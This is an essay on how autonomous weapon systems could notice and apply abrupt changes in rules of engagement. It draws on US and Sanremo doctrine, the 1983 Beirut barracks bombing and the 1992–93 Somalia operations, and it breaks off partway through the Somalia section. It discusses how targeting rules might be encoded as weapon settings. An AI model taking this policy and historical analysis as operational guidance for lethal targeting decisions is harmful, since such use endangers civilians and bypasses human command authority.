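# How autonomous military systems should handle abrupt changes in rules of engagement

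## What rules of engagement are and how they change

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a competent authority that state when, where, how and against whom armed forces may use force. Nearly every modern military issues them. A government or commander writes ROE for one operation and can rewrite them overnight, unlike the law of war, which changes slowly and applies in every armed conflict. The rules for opening fire change with a force's task. A force that arrives to fight an army may be guarding food convoys a month later, or policing a crowd the same afternoon.

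US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Soldiers have repeatedly acted on outdated rules, sometimes because the new order never reached them and sometimes because nobody told them the situation had changed. An autonomous weapon can go wrong in the same ways, and because no person decides on each shot, there are fewer chances to catch the mistake. The question is how such a weapon could notice that the rules have changed, apply the new ones, and hand the decision back to people when it cannot determine which rules apply.

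### Who writes the rules

The American system is unusually well documented, although much of its core text is secret. That text, the Standing Rules of Engagement, sets baseline rules for operations outside US territory. The Secretary of Defense approves it, and the current version dates from 2005. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of the handbook Army lawyers write for colleagues in the field, describes how the system works. Commanders add "supplemental measures" to the baseline for a particular region or mission. Lawyers help draft them, but the commander is responsible for the result. Elsewhere, a national government or the governing body of an organization such as the United Nations may authorize ROE, according to the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009). ROE are binding commands in some countries and only guidance in others.

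Law, policy and military purpose each shape ROE. Law sets the outer limit, since ROE "must always be in accordance with the laws of war" (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Cole and colleagues stress that a policy direction cannot authorize force that the law forbids. Policy usually narrows what the law would allow. A government may put certain targets or weapons off limits because it fears escalation or wants to keep foreign opinion on its side. Military purpose also narrows or widens the rules. Troops abroad on a training exercise may have authority to fire only in self-defence, while an invading army may attack enemy soldiers on sight.

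The two handbooks differ on what a commander may do when the rules do not mention a measure. Under the American standing rules, a commander may generally use any available weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted it. Cole and colleagues, who wrote for multinational forces, chose the opposite default and said the commander must assume there is no authority for an unmentioned measure beyond self-defence. People can work under either default as long as they know which one applies. When the rules are written into software, the default determines what the machine does in every case the drafters overlooked.

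### Conduct, status and certainty

Most ROE depend on a few terms. A *hostile act* is an attack or other use of force against one's own forces, or against people and property that the orders place under their protection. *Hostile intent* is the threat of an imminent hostile act. Either one permits force in self-defence, and under the American rules a unit commander always has the right and the duty to defend the unit, whatever the mission rules restrict. The American definition of "imminent" is looser than the everyday meaning, because it "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Troops at any level may judge whether a threat is imminent from the facts they have at the time.

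Cole and colleagues list possible signs of hostile intent, including aiming a weapon, closing to within firing range, illuminating a ship with targeting radar and ignoring a warning, but they say no checklist can settle the matter. They also list ways a force can provoke a response that helps reveal intent, such as calling out, putting up a barrier, altering course to see whether the other side follows, or firing a warning shot.

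A *declared hostile force* is a group whose members troops may attack because of who they are, without waiting for a threatening act. Army lawyers write that "the basis for engagement shifts from conduct to status". Troops still may not attack members who surrender or are too wounded or sick to fight. Only a few senior authorities can make the declaration, and it is probably the largest single change that ROE can undergo, because it removes the need for provocation.

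Attack by status depends on *positive identification*, the required degree of certainty that a person or object is a lawful target. American soldiers and marines in Iraq carried a laminated card, reproduced in Human Rights Watch's *Rules of Engagement for U.S. Military Forces in Iraq*, that set the standard at "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". A soldier who could not reach that certainty had to contact the next higher commander for a decision. The card thus required what the later literature on machines calls deference, which means stopping, asking or obeying when a human with authority should decide.

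### An armed man at a corner

A patrol turns into a street and sees a man at the far corner holding a rifle, muzzle down. He has not noticed them. The soldiers are reasonably certain, from good intelligence, that he belongs to an armed group their government is fighting. May they shoot him?

Which uses of force are permitted at a given time and place depends on the law, orders and mission, which together may be called the normative context. Either of two bodies of rules may govern a situation. Conduct-of-hostilities rules cover fighting an enemy in armed conflict, and law-enforcement rules, which derive mainly from human rights law, cover policing. Gaggioli (2013) set out the differences in *The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts*, a report on a meeting of 22 experts that the International Committee of the Red Cross held in Geneva in January 2012.

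Under conduct-of-hostilities rules, the patrol may fire on the man without warning. The law presumes that force against a legitimate target is necessary, so the soldiers do not have to show that arresting him was impossible. The attack is unlawful if it can be expected to harm the neighbours or other civilians out of proportion to the military advantage. Harm to the man himself does not count in that assessment. The soldiers must also take care to spare civilians in how they carry out the attack.

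Under law-enforcement rules, shooting him at this point would be unlawful, because lethal force is a last resort against an imminent threat to life and he is not yet threatening anyone. The patrol must now weigh his life as well as the bystanders' lives. It should try to arrest him, warn him if it can, and use the least force necessary, including less-than-lethal weapons if it has them. The duty of precaution also starts earlier, because the people who planned the patrol should have planned to avoid using force at all.

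Now suppose he sees the soldiers and raises the rifle to aim. Both sets of rules then give the same answer, because he poses an imminent threat to life under policing law and shows hostile intent under the ROE. They differ only in the time before he moves, when nothing a camera could record would show which set applies.

ROE can also produce a result between these two. If conduct-of-hostilities rules apply but no competent authority has declared the man's group hostile, the patrol must wait for a hostile act or hostile intent even though the law of war would let it fire.

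Lawyers disagree about where the boundary between the law of hostilities and policing law lies. In the foreword to Gaggioli's report, Knut Dörmann, then head of the Red Cross legal division, described three views. Some scholars hold that the law of hostilities displaces policing law in armed conflict. Others think policing law prevails in civil wars because the rules of hostilities are too imprecise there. A third group thinks the answer depends on the location, the intensity of the violence and the state's control over the area. The first case the experts debated involved an isolated fighter who was asleep. The 22 experts needed two days in Geneva for five such cases, so a patrol can hardly work out the answer on the spot and needs to have it in its orders beforehand.

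### How a change reaches the person who fires

A change of rules usually starts as a political decision, for instance that an operation has moved from combat to stabilization. In the American system, measures approved by the president or the Secretary of Defense go to the combatant commander, the four-star officer responsible for a region. That officer adds measures within his or her authority and sends the package to a subordinate task force, whose commander adds more and distributes the message to the units. Cole and colleagues provide separate message formats for requesting a rule, authorizing it and putting it into effect. Military lawyers brief the staff, officers and sergeants train the troops, and each soldier receives a pocket card. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement* compares the card to the smallest in a set of Russian dolls, with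 each set of rules fitting inside those of the commander above. Mark Martins, a retired brigadier general and military lawyer, counted up to nine levels at which subordinates add detail to the standing rules.

Troops can get mixed signals about the use of force before anyone writes an order. On March 2, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised that "no stupid rules of engagement" would govern the operation against Iran. On May 26, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, sent them a memo on their duty to protect civilians, in which he wrote that the law of armed conflict "is not a constraint on our lethality". Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) reports that Cooper's spokesman called the memo a general reminder, so it may not have been a response to Hegseth. Neither statement changed a rule, but a corporal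 who hears both has to guess which one describes what superiors will expect at the next checkpoint.

Messages also go missing. The Army lawyers warn that ROE may be "quite fluid" in the first days of an operation, and advise colleagues to recheck the message traffic for anything they overlooked and to keep in touch with the lawyers one level up. Serial numbers on the messages help show which version is current. Each commander may add restrictions, so neighbouring units can have different rules without either being in error. There are more differences in a coalition because each country has its own law on matters as basic as self-defence.

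An old rules-of-engagement card looks much like a new one, so the Army lawyers propose either printing the new rules on card of a different colour and then collecting and destroying the old cards, or putting an "as of" date on every card. Where planners know in advance that the rules will change between phases, they should print the rules for all the phases on a single card. The lawyers acknowledge that none of this helps under fire, because nobody consults a card then.

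In *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces*, Martins (1994) examined that last step, from the rule to a soldier's decision to fire. He argued that armies treated ROE as legislation, expecting a well-drafted text to produce the right behaviour, and so neglected how people think under stress. Once shooting starts, soldiers follow whatever principles repeated or powerful experience has fixed in their minds. They may then respond too tentatively to an attack, or strike too aggressively and kill people who pose no threat. Martins wanted a short set of standing rules that soldiers would practise in varied scenarios, with a fixed format for adding what a particular operation required. If habit governs the decision to fire, soldiers will probably follow the old rule they trained on for months rather than one issued this morning, unless the change is small and falls in a part of the rules where they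 have learned to expect changes.

Some evidence suggests that the chain can work. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, lawyers of the Third Infantry Division reported that all of the division's soldiers had understood the rules for the use of force, both in Kuwait and as the division went to war. They credited thorough training and the cards. The report deserves some caution because the lawyers' office was responsible for the training. It also concerns a change that everyone had expected for months, which is the easiest kind. According to the Military.com article *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026), troops complain about ROE most when the rules are complex, change often or are poorly explained.

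### Tightening, loosening and changes nobody announces

A *tightening* of the rules permits less force, and a *loosening* permits more. General Stanley McChrystal tightened the rules in Afghanistan in 2009 with a directive that raised the standards for airstrikes in support of ground troops. US military analysts later found that the directive had helped reduce civilian casualties from airpower. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed that President Trump had loosened the rules by approving the repeal of limits on raids and airstrikes abroad. The Hill's *Hegseth confirms report on Trump easing rules on military raids, airstrikes* reports that the new directive let US forces target a wider range of people than the senior leaders of terrorist organizations.

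The American rules treat the two directions differently. Supplemental measures that only the president, the Secretary of Defense or a combatant commander can approve are generally permissive. Those that lower commanders can issue on their own are all restrictive. A captain can therefore forbid something a general has allowed, but cannot allow something the general has forbidden. (If a subordinate tightens rules that the Secretary approved, the Secretary must hear of it.)

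There is good reason to let restrictions take effect easily and to demand more proof before a unit acts on a new permission. A unit that misses a new restriction may kill someone it had no authority to kill, while one that misses a new permission passes up an attack it could have made and can still defend itself in the meantime. This reasoning is weaker when commanders loosen the rules because a new danger has appeared, since a unit still waiting for a clear hostile act may wait too long.

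An order that loosens or tightens the rules has a date, a serial number and an issuing authority, but a change in the situation can alter what force is allowed without leaving any such record. If the man at the corner drops his rifle and raises his hands, the patrol may no longer shoot him, even though its orders are the same. If someone in a rioting crowd opens fire, the patrol may use force that would have been a crime a minute earlier. Dörmann noted that civil unrest during an armed conflict can turn into combat very quickly, and that fighters sometimes hide among the rioters, so the rules for policing and the rules for combat seem to apply at once in the same place.

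Some rules name in advance the event that will change them. The 800th Military Police Brigade went into Iraq under rules that treated Iraqi military and paramilitary forces as hostile until a declared cessation of hostilities. Under the invasion force's laminated card, those forces became hostile only "on order". Both rules depend on someone announcing the change and on the news reaching the troops, and neither covers the case in which the fighting has stopped but no one has declared it over.

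### The three block war

General Charles Krulak, commandant of the US Marine Corps from 1995 to 1999, gave this kind of rapid change its best-known name, the "three block war". In a 1997 speech, he imagined marines feeding refugees, then holding two warring tribes apart, then fighting a lethal battle, on the same day and "all within three city blocks". He drew on marines' experience in Somalia and the former Yugoslavia. The operations could follow one another, but Boggs (2000), in *Joint Task Force Commanders and the "Three Block War"*, thought they would more likely run simultaneously.

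*The strategic corporal* (Krulak, 1999) illustrates the idea with a story, which Franklin Annis retells for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A fictional Corporal Hernandez leads a squad delivering aid in a failed African state while peacekeeping and fighting go on in nearby blocks. Hernandez has to work out which block the squad is in and how much force is appropriate there. Krulak proposed preparing corporals for such decisions by developing their character, giving them professional education and having good leaders set an example.

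The Canadian army took up the phrase in 2004–05 under Lieutenant-General Rick Hillier and made it a foundation of its training and then of national defence policy. Dorn and Varey (2008), in *Fatally flawed*, argue that the idea was unfit for that role. Nobody had defined the blocks. Krulak's occasional "mid-intensity" battle became "high-intensity" fighting in Canadian documents, the order of the blocks kept changing, and one version put counterinsurgency under peace support. The word "war" put the emphasis on combat, and soldiers who default to combat may miss other ways of reaching their goal. Local people could not tell an aid convoy from an offensive one. Dorn and Varey also write that the concept makes changes in the environment "more difficult to discern". A force that expects to do everything at once has no clear point at which it must check whether its mission has changed.

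Dorn and Varey's evidence from Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan, is mixed. Canadian soldiers there sometimes handed out aid to people they had just been fighting, which illustrates the confusion well. The death rate is weaker evidence. Canada lost about 1.5 per cent of its deployed troops a year in 2006 and 2007, against 0.68 per cent for Britain and 0.43 per cent for the United States, but Dorn and Varey acknowledge that the Canadians were concentrated in one of the most dangerous parts of the country. Kandahar would have been dangerous under any doctrine. The Canadian army dropped the concept in 2007.

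Annis accepts most of this criticism but still defends Krulak, because he thinks Krulak was always writing about training junior leaders, not about strategy. The two positions are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests. Dorn and Varey grant that the metaphor realistically describes some confused tactical situations, but they object to planning for the confusion instead of avoiding it. They would rather give a force one clear mandate and change it openly when the mission changes.

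### Why the problem is harder for a machine

Krulak's remedy was a better corporal, but an autonomous weapon system has no corporal to interpret its orders. It stores its rules as settings: a target description, an area, a time limit and a confidence threshold. When the orders change, someone has to translate them into new settings and get those to the weapon, and the radio link may be jammed when they are due. Air-defence crews already do similar work when they configure a machine to match a weapons control status (free, tight or hold), an order that fixes how certain they must be before firing. "Do not fire north of the river" is easy to translate, but "This is now a humanitarian operation" is not, because its meaning depends on many judgements that a soldier makes without listing them. Changes that nobody announces are even harder to handle. A soldier who notices that the shops have reopened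 and the neighbouring platoon has stopped shooting feels uneasy and asks the sergeant. A weapon responds only to what its sensors measure and its designers foresaw, and an armed man at the corner produces the same sensor readings under either body of law. If its picture of the situation is out of date, every other weapon with the same software and settings is likely to make the same mistake.

An autonomous system has some advantages over soldiers when rules of engagement change. It has no outdated rules card, no months of habit to unlearn, and no fear. If the rules are tightened in a form the system can represent, it can apply the change immediately and in full, unlike an infantry battalion. It is weaker when nobody sends the change or nobody can express it as a setting. In those cases it would have to defer to a human, which requires first detecting that its own rules may no longer apply.

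## Beirut, 1982–83: the danger changed and the rules did not

The US Marines at Beirut International Airport in 1983 had six months to notice that their rules of engagement no longer matched the danger. Almost everyone above them in the chain of command saw Beirut becoming more hostile, but the marines still had a peacekeeping force's rules on October 23, when a suicide bomber drove a truck into the building where many of them slept and killed 241 US military personnel. The main account comes from the DOD Commission (1983), a five-member panel that the Secretary of Defense convened two weeks after the attack. Most writers call it the Long Commission after its chairman, retired admiral Robert Long. It interviewed more than 125 witnesses, from policymakers in Washington to Lebanese privates.

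### A mission called presence

Israel invaded Lebanon in June 1982 to break the military power of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). American, French and Italian troops oversaw the evacuation of PLO fighters from Beirut and left by September 10. Four days later a bomb killed Lebanon's president-elect, and that week Christian militiamen massacred hundreds of civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps. The three countries sent their troops back. About 1,200 American marines began landing on September 29 and took up positions around the airport.

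The Marines had orders to help create conditions in which the Lebanese army could do its job in the Beirut area. They were not to engage in combat, and could use force only to defend themselves or Lebanese soldiers operating with them. Their mission amounted to "presence", which meant being visible without looking threatening. Kelley (1983), in *Remarks by the Commandant of the Marine Corps*, told a Senate committee that no military dictionary lists presence as a mission.

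According to the DOD Commission, the marines' safety depended on fairly calm surroundings, the Lebanese army securing the area, a short stay, and the force leaving if anyone attacked it. Planners expected the operation to last 60 days, but the marines were still there a year later. Commanders had orders to be ready to withdraw if hostile action required it, but the orders did not define how much hostile action would require withdrawal.

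The original rules suited the first months, when most Lebanese welcomed the marines. The rules defined a hostile act as firing, launching or releasing a weapon at the force or at troops working with it. Read literally, that definition made a truck bomb a hostile act only when it exploded. The rules did not define "hostile threat". If an armed group crossed the marines' lines, the marines had to warn it. If it refused to leave, they had to report it and ask for guidance.

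The marines were supposed to stay neutral while helping the Lebanese army, but these aims conflicted from the start. Cox, in *H-Gram 080*, a history for the US Navy, writes that most Lebanese Muslims saw that army as one more Christian militia. The marines began training the army in November 1982.

### The white card and the blue card

On April 18, 1983, a vehicle bomb destroyed the US embassy in Beirut and killed 17 Americans and more than 40 other people. Embassy staff moved to other buildings, and a detachment of marines went to guard them. On May 1 the marine commander asked for specific rules against attackers who came by car or on foot. US European Command, the regional headquarters in Germany, issued them six days later. Under these rules, trying to breach a barrier or roadblock on the way to the embassy buildings was a hostile act, so a guard could shoot at a vehicle before anyone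 in it had used a weapon. Each marine on embassy duty carried the rules on a blue card.

Marines everywhere else carried a white card. It told those on post to keep a loaded magazine in the weapon but no round in the chamber, unless an officer ordered otherwise or they had to act in immediate self-defence. They were also to call on local forces to help in any self-defence effort and to return fire only at a distinct target. The U.S. Marine Corps' *US Marines in Lebanon 1982-1984* dates ten such rules to early 1983, before the embassy bombing. If that date is right, the bombing did not change the airport rules.

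The DOD Commission concluded that having two cards led marines at the airport to feel that terrorism was less dangerous there than at the embassy. Marines who had served in both places confirmed this in interviews. The commission wrote that the airport rules conditioned marines there to "respond less aggressively to unusual vehicular or pedestrian activity" at their perimeter. The mission's emphasis on being visible and peaceful added to this effect, which fits Martins's later argument that habit governs the decision to fire.

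The text of the rules was less clearly at fault. European Command believed that the original rules of September 1982 already let the marines at the airport stop a vehicle by force. It had written new rules for the embassy only because guarding other people's buildings went beyond self-defence. Colonel Tim Geraghty, who commanded the marines from May 30, thought the new authority applied only to the embassy guards. This disagreement emerged only after the truck bombing, when the naval task force asked for permission to fire on speeding vehicles that ignored signals to stop, and European Command replied that the marines already had it. The commission thought headquarters should have explicitly extended the embassy rules to the whole force.

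### How the marines became a party to the war

Over the summer the Lebanese army fought Druze and Shiite militias, and shells began to land at the airport. The marines returned fire for the first time on August 28. An attack the next day killed two marines and wounded fourteen, according to President Reagan's report to Congress (Reagan Library, 1983).

Whether marines could use force still depended on what an opponent was doing at that moment. An account from the Marine Corps Association describes marines who could fire back only until the militiamen stopped shooting. The militiamen then strolled out of their building with rifles slung, pointed their fingers like guns and shouted "Bang! Bang!" Veterans told the American Legion (2013) that a unit under fire had to radio in, identify the source and request permission to shoot back. One unit "started to make sure our radios didn't work", which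 let the senior marine on the spot decide. These are memories from thirty years later, but they suggest that people bound by rules that seem plainly out of date may cut the link that would bring them new ones.

Israeli troops withdrew from the hills above the airport on September 4, and militias soon threatened to defeat the Lebanese army at Suq-al-Gharb, a town on the high ground. Washington decided on September 12 that holding the town was essential to the marines' safety, so it counted naval gunfire and air strikes supporting the army as self-defence, which the existing rules allowed. European Command's message relaying the decision added that nothing in it "shall be construed as changing the mission or ROE". US destroyers fired in support of the army at Suq-al-Gharb on September 19.

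The DOD Commission judged that this support confirmed the marines as belligerents in the eyes of the army's enemies. But the Druze leader Walid Jumblatt had already accused the marines of siding with a Christian party on August 25, before they had fired a shot. The commission could not determine whether the naval gunfire led to the truck bombing, and the officials it interviewed disagreed. It did find that by the end of September "not one of the initial conditions" behind the mission statement still held.

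No order announced this change. The closest thing to an announcement was the message of September 12, which told its readers that the rules had not changed.

### Six seconds on a Sunday morning

At about 6:22 a.m. on October 23, a yellow Mercedes truck accelerated through a public car park south of the marines' headquarters building. It ran over a barbed-wire barrier, passed between two guard posts and through an open gate, and went around sewer pipes laid as obstacles. It then flattened the sergeant's sandbagged booth and exploded in the lobby. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) estimated that the blast was equivalent to more than 12,000 pounds of TNT. About 350 people, a quarter of the battalion, lived and worked in and around the building. Almost at the same time, a second bomber hit the French barracks, killing 58 people, according to *The Making of a Tragedy* (2023).

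The sentries on either side of the truck's path had unloaded rifles. Geraghty had forbidden magazines in weapons at the interior posts because an accidental shot might hurt a civilian. That was stricter than the white card, which called for a loaded magazine. The restriction worried every marine the commission asked about it, and the sentries from those two posts were the most outspoken.

The sentries understood at once what the truck was. *The Making of a Tragedy* quotes one of them, Lance Corporal Eddie DiFranco, as saying that as soon as he saw it, "I knew what was going to happen." One sentry inserted a magazine, chambered a round and took aim, but by then the truck was inside the building.

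### Who knew, and who could act

Between May and the attack, intelligence agencies sent more than 100 warnings of car bombs. Kelley told the Senate that some included the cars' makes, colours and licence numbers, and that the guards received them. No warning gave the time, place or method of the October attack, and the specific threats seldom materialized. Repeated false alarms make the next warning easy to dismiss, but its weight should depend on how often such warnings precede a real attack.

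Other people had better information. The FBI had found that the embassy bombers used gas bottles to turn a small charge into a very large blast. Its report circulated only within the FBI, the CIA and the State Department, and nobody gave Geraghty the details until after his own headquarters had been bombed. European Command's special assistant for security inspected the embassy ruins and concluded that a "more spectacular attack" would follow and that US military forces were the most logical target. His staff then dispersed the members of a separate US military office in Beirut among several buildings. He discussed the threat with the marine commander but did not inspect the marines' defences, because he had no mandate to do so and thought it improper to ask an operational commander to let him.

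In August the marines did the reverse and moved about 150 more men into the headquarters building, because its reinforced concrete had withstood Israeli artillery. The building protected them well against shells, and no one inside was hurt in 13 months. Two American organizations in Beirut were preparing for different kinds of attack, and neither seems to have realized that their preparations differed.

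The authority to act was spread out too. European Command could rewrite the rules. The naval commander offshore could declare a force hostile. Geraghty could load the rifles, disperse his men and ask for new rules, as his predecessor had done for the embassy. But the DOD Commission found that his superiors generally regarded security ashore as his responsibility alone. Senior officers who visited recommended no improvements, which reinforced his view that his arrangements were adequate. On October 18, five days before the truck bombing, European Command did suggest to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that Washington reassess the mission and consider withdrawal.

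Kelley argued that no reasonable commander could have foreseen the attack, because the bomb was so large and was delivered differently from the embassy bomb. His point about size is fair, since FBI experts had never examined a larger conventional explosion. But Cox describes the embassy bomb as a suicide van, which makes the argument about delivery weak. Jenkins (1984), in *The Lessons of Beirut*, told the commission that the October attack fitted several existing trends in terrorism. The commission accepted that the attack was "beyond the imagination" of those responsible for security, but still blamed Geraghty, the battalion commander under him and the chain of command above him. A House subcommittee was harsher, finding "very serious errors in judgment" throughout the chain of command and approving its report by 9 votes to 3, according to Time's *The Marines draw heavy fire for laxity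 in the Beirut bombing*.

### Would looser rules have stopped the truck?

The blue-card rules probably would not have stopped the bombing, though they might have saved lives. Under them, a sentry with a loaded rifle could have fired as soon as the truck hit the wire. The commanders had also relaxed the prescribed alert measures. The DOD Commission could not determine whether full compliance with those measures would have prevented some or all of the disaster, but it would not dismiss the possibility.

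The sentry would have had very little time, since Kelley estimated that the whole attack took about six seconds, in which a truck at 35 miles an hour covers some 300 feet. The guard posts had rifles but no anti-tank weapons, and Kelley estimated that only a massive concrete wall would have stopped a vehicle of that weight and speed. Even a perfect shot would have left the bomb close to the building. The commission believed that an explosion in the roadway, some 330 feet away, would probably still have caused major damage and significant casualties. But it could have killed many fewer than 241 people, because the building's covered courtyard confined the actual blast and made it far more destructive.

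Spreading the men out, closing the gate and putting a solid barrier across the approach would have helped more than a new card, and none of these steps required changing the rules of engagement. The cards may have mattered more at about 5 a.m., when a sentry saw a similar yellow truck enter the car park, circle once and leave. He did not report it because it did not stop. It may have been a different truck, since large construction vehicles often stayed at the airport overnight. Still, a marine who had learned at the embassy to treat vehicles as possible weapons might have reported it, which would have given the guard more than an hour to prepare.

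Looser rules would also have carried a risk. The airport handled about 3,000 vehicles a day, and a guard who could fire on any fast car would probably have eventually killed a driver who missed a signal. Geraghty was right to worry about civilians, and his precautions would have made sense in Beirut in 1982, but the city had changed since then.

### A machine at the guard post

If an automated gun had stood between the car park and the building, six seconds would have been ample time for it to fire, so its rules would have mattered more than the sentries' rules did. Under the original definition of a hostile act, it would have tracked the truck to the lobby without firing. Under the blue card's definition, it could have fired when the truck reached the wire, but it would also have fired on a taxi that had taken a wrong turn. The sentries recognized the truck bomb on sight, regardless of the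 rules on their cards, but the gun would have recognized it only if its designers had anticipated such an attack.

A machine that checked for new orders would not have learned that its rules were out of date, because the white card was the current version and European Command had just confirmed that nothing had changed. A system that changes its rules only on command will miss any change its commanders miss. In Beirut it would also have been left without an authority that headquarters saw no need to send, thinking it had already given it. Most of the evidence that conditions had changed was in an FBI report or a Druze leader's speech, where no sensor at the airport could detect it. But a machine could have counted the incoming rounds and compared them with the calm on which its rules were based, provided someone had recorded that assumption along with the rules.

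Beirut also weakens the case for treating the more restrictive rule as the safe one. That approach works when the main danger is killing someone without authority, but here the outdated rules were too restrictive and left the marines themselves exposed. A weapon that defaulted to its tightest settings whenever the situation was unclear would have been no more useful than the marines' unloaded rifles. Whether a machine should ever loosen its own rules is a harder question, but it could be useful without doing so. It could have reported the truck at 5 a.m., or prompted an officer to check whether rules written for a calm city still applied under shellfire.

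## Somalia, 1992–93: aid, disarmament and combat under successive rules

The foreign troops who went to Somalia in December 1992 worked under several sets of rules within a year, unlike the marines in Beirut, who kept one set for too long. The troops first came to protect food deliveries, but by the summer of 1993 a UN force was disarming militias and hunting Mohamed Farah Aidid, who led one of them. The rules for opening fire changed with the task and also differed between contingents. On one night in March 1993, they differed between members of the same Canadian platoon. Krulak's fictional African state, with its aid convoys and gun battles on neighbouring blocks, resembles Mogadishu in these months.

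### Guarding the food

Somalia had no working government, and looting and gang fighting kept about four-fifths of the food entering the country from the people who needed it. On December 3, 1992, the UN Security Council authorized a US-led coalition, the Unified Task Force (UNITAF), to protect the relief effort. Its first troops landed six days later.

UNITAF had to explain its rules to Somalis as well as to its own soldiers, and it did this partly by leaflet. According to Psywarrior's *Enforcing Security Rules*, a web page about the campaign, the rules varied somewhat between the major towns. In Afgooye, UNITAF banned machine guns, mortars, roadblocks, the open carrying of any weapon, and "technicals", which were militia pickup trucks with mounted heavy guns. In Mogadishu, people could at first carry weapons if they did not point them at UNITAF troops or threaten the troops. Continuing violence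 eventually led UNITAF to ban all weapons from the city's streets, so a person carrying a rifle as before would now be breaking the rules.

A leaflet reproduced in Psywarrior's *PSYOP Support* called looting and stone-throwing criminal, but said troops could use deadly force only if someone threatened them or they believed someone was doing so. Pointing even a toy gun counted as a threat.

UNITAF issued an ultimatum ordering the forces of a commander known as Morgan to leave a valley in the south by midnight on February 25, 1993 and move to agreed locations. Any force found elsewhere after that "will be engaged by UNITAF forces". This would have been the easiest of the rules in Somalia to give to a machine, because it consisted of an area, a deadline and a type of target. However, the machine would still have needed a way to tell Morgan's men from anyone else's.

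### Shots at people who ran

By February the crowds in Mogadishu had turned surly. A 1994 review from the U.S. Naval Institute describes marines driving through streets where people threw rocks and sometimes ran up to steal loose gear. Two shootings that month, two days and a few blocks apart, led to legal proceedings against marines.

In the first, on February 2, 13-year-old Ahmed Abdi Omar reached into a moving vehicle and pulled the prescription sunglasses off Gunnery Sergeant Harry Conde's face. Conde fired a shotgun round from a grenade launcher. The pellets tore Omar's colon and hit a 17-year-old bystander. Conde claimed self-defence at his court-martial (Los Angeles Times, *Marine Guilty of Assault in Shooting of Somali Youths*, 1993). The issue was whether he had fired in fear or in revenge as the boy fled. He weakened his defence by admitting that a minute or two after the shooting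 he told his driver the thieves "must have a hell of a headache". The panel convicted him of assault, which could have brought ten years in prison, but only lowered him one grade and fined him a month's pay, $1,706.

In the second case, a marine named Johnson fired a single rifle shot and killed a boy who had not obeyed an order to halt. The Los Angeles Times' *Inquiry Studies Case Against Marine* reports that, at a preliminary hearing on whether Johnson should face a court-martial, the prosecuting officer said the boy had been "murdered". Johnson's lawyer replied that the marine had merely followed standing orders and the rules of engagement.

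In a similar Army case, a court-martial convicted Specialist James Mowris of the negligent homicide of a Somali civilian. The panel also complained that "rules of engagement, in general, were not clearly stated to the soldiers". It singled out Mowris's platoon and squad leaders for firing warning shots to stop civilians whom they suspected only because they were running away, and called this negligence by the chain of command.

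Other marines could learn from Conde's case that theft did not justify shooting, or at least not once the thief had turned to run. They may also have concluded from the small penalty that a panel of their peers would be lenient with a man with a good record. The Mowris verdict was harder to learn from, because the panel blamed both the soldier and the people who had instructed him. Colonel Fred Peck, the US military spokesman, told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that commanders always worry that such hearings will have a chilling effect on troops. Courts are also slow to clarify rules. Conde's verdict came nine weeks after the shot, when UNITAF had only about another month to run.

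### The United Nations takes over

On March 26, 1993, the Security Council created a successor to UNITAF, the second United Nations Operation in Somalia (UNOSOM II), which formally took over on May 4. UNITAF had restricted where and how people could carry weapons. The new force's mandate, according to Wikipedia's *United Nations Operation in Somalia II*, included disarming the militias and helping Somalis rebuild a state.

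UNOSOM II's Fragmentary Order 39 loosened the rules by treating organized armed militias, gun-mounted trucks known as technicals, and other crew-served weapons (those that need more than one person to operate) as threats in themselves. Troops could now engage them without provocation. The permission did not extend to looters or unarmed intruders.

A fragmentary order changes part of an earlier order without restating the rest. This saves time, but a contingent then needs the original order and every amendment to know the current rules. A contingent that missed fragmentary order 39 would still have had rules that looked complete but were out of date.

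On June 5 gunmen linked to Aidid's faction killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers. The Security Council called for the arrest of those responsible, and the UN force set out to capture Aidid. American special forces joined the search in August. On October 3 and 4, ten months after the intervention began with escorts for food trucks, a raid on Aidid's lieutenants turned into a street battle in which 18 American soldiers and several hundred Somalis died.

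The forces in Somalia did not all answer to the same authority. In The American Spectator's *Rules of Engagement and Command Decisions*, a retired Marine colonel recalls that in late August 1993 a US logistics unit at the UN headquarters asked for help against snipers firing from an old fruit factory. The colonel supervised trained counter-snipers in the same compound, but had to explain that the State Department controlled them. Governments also limited where their contingents could go and what they could do. *Peace by Committee*, a study of multinational peace operations, finds that such limits cannot be eliminated and that commanders have to compensate for them.

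### One Canadian battle group, several cards

The best-documented confusion in Somalia arose within the Canadian contingent. Canada had planned to send the Canadian Airborne Regiment on a UN peacekeeping mission based at the northern port of Bossasso. In early December 1992 Canada joined UNITAF instead, so the soldiers were preparing for peace enforcement, which allowed more force and carried more danger. Their area of operations was still uncertain on December 7, and they eventually deployed around the inland town of Belet Huen.

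The Somalia Commission of Inquiry's *Dishonoured Legacy* (1997) found that officials in Ottawa wrote the Canadian force's rules of engagement in less than a week, without a written statement of Canada's political aims, an assessment of the risks or any doctrine on how to draft rules for a joint force. They finished on December 11. The first soldiers left two days later and received their rules-of-engagement cards as they boarded the bus.

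Lieutenant-Colonel Carol Mathieu, who commanded the battle group built around the regiment, had produced that first card with his deputy. Colonel Serge Labbé, who commanded all Canadian forces in the operation, then asked headquarters for another, which was ready in English and French on December 23. A third version went to Ottawa for printing in February. One version made the use of force depend on necessity and proportionality, while others omitted both conditions. The commission believed the differences "contributed significantly" to the confusion.

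The troops had no training on the Somalia rules before they left, though training could have made up for bad cards. Major Pommet, a company commander, testified that his soldiers had practised the rules for the former Yugoslavia. In Somalia, each officer decided whether to train the troops on the rules. Pommet called his soldiers together several times and tested them on invented situations. A warrant officer in another company, 2 Commando, could not remember ever practising a decision to shoot.

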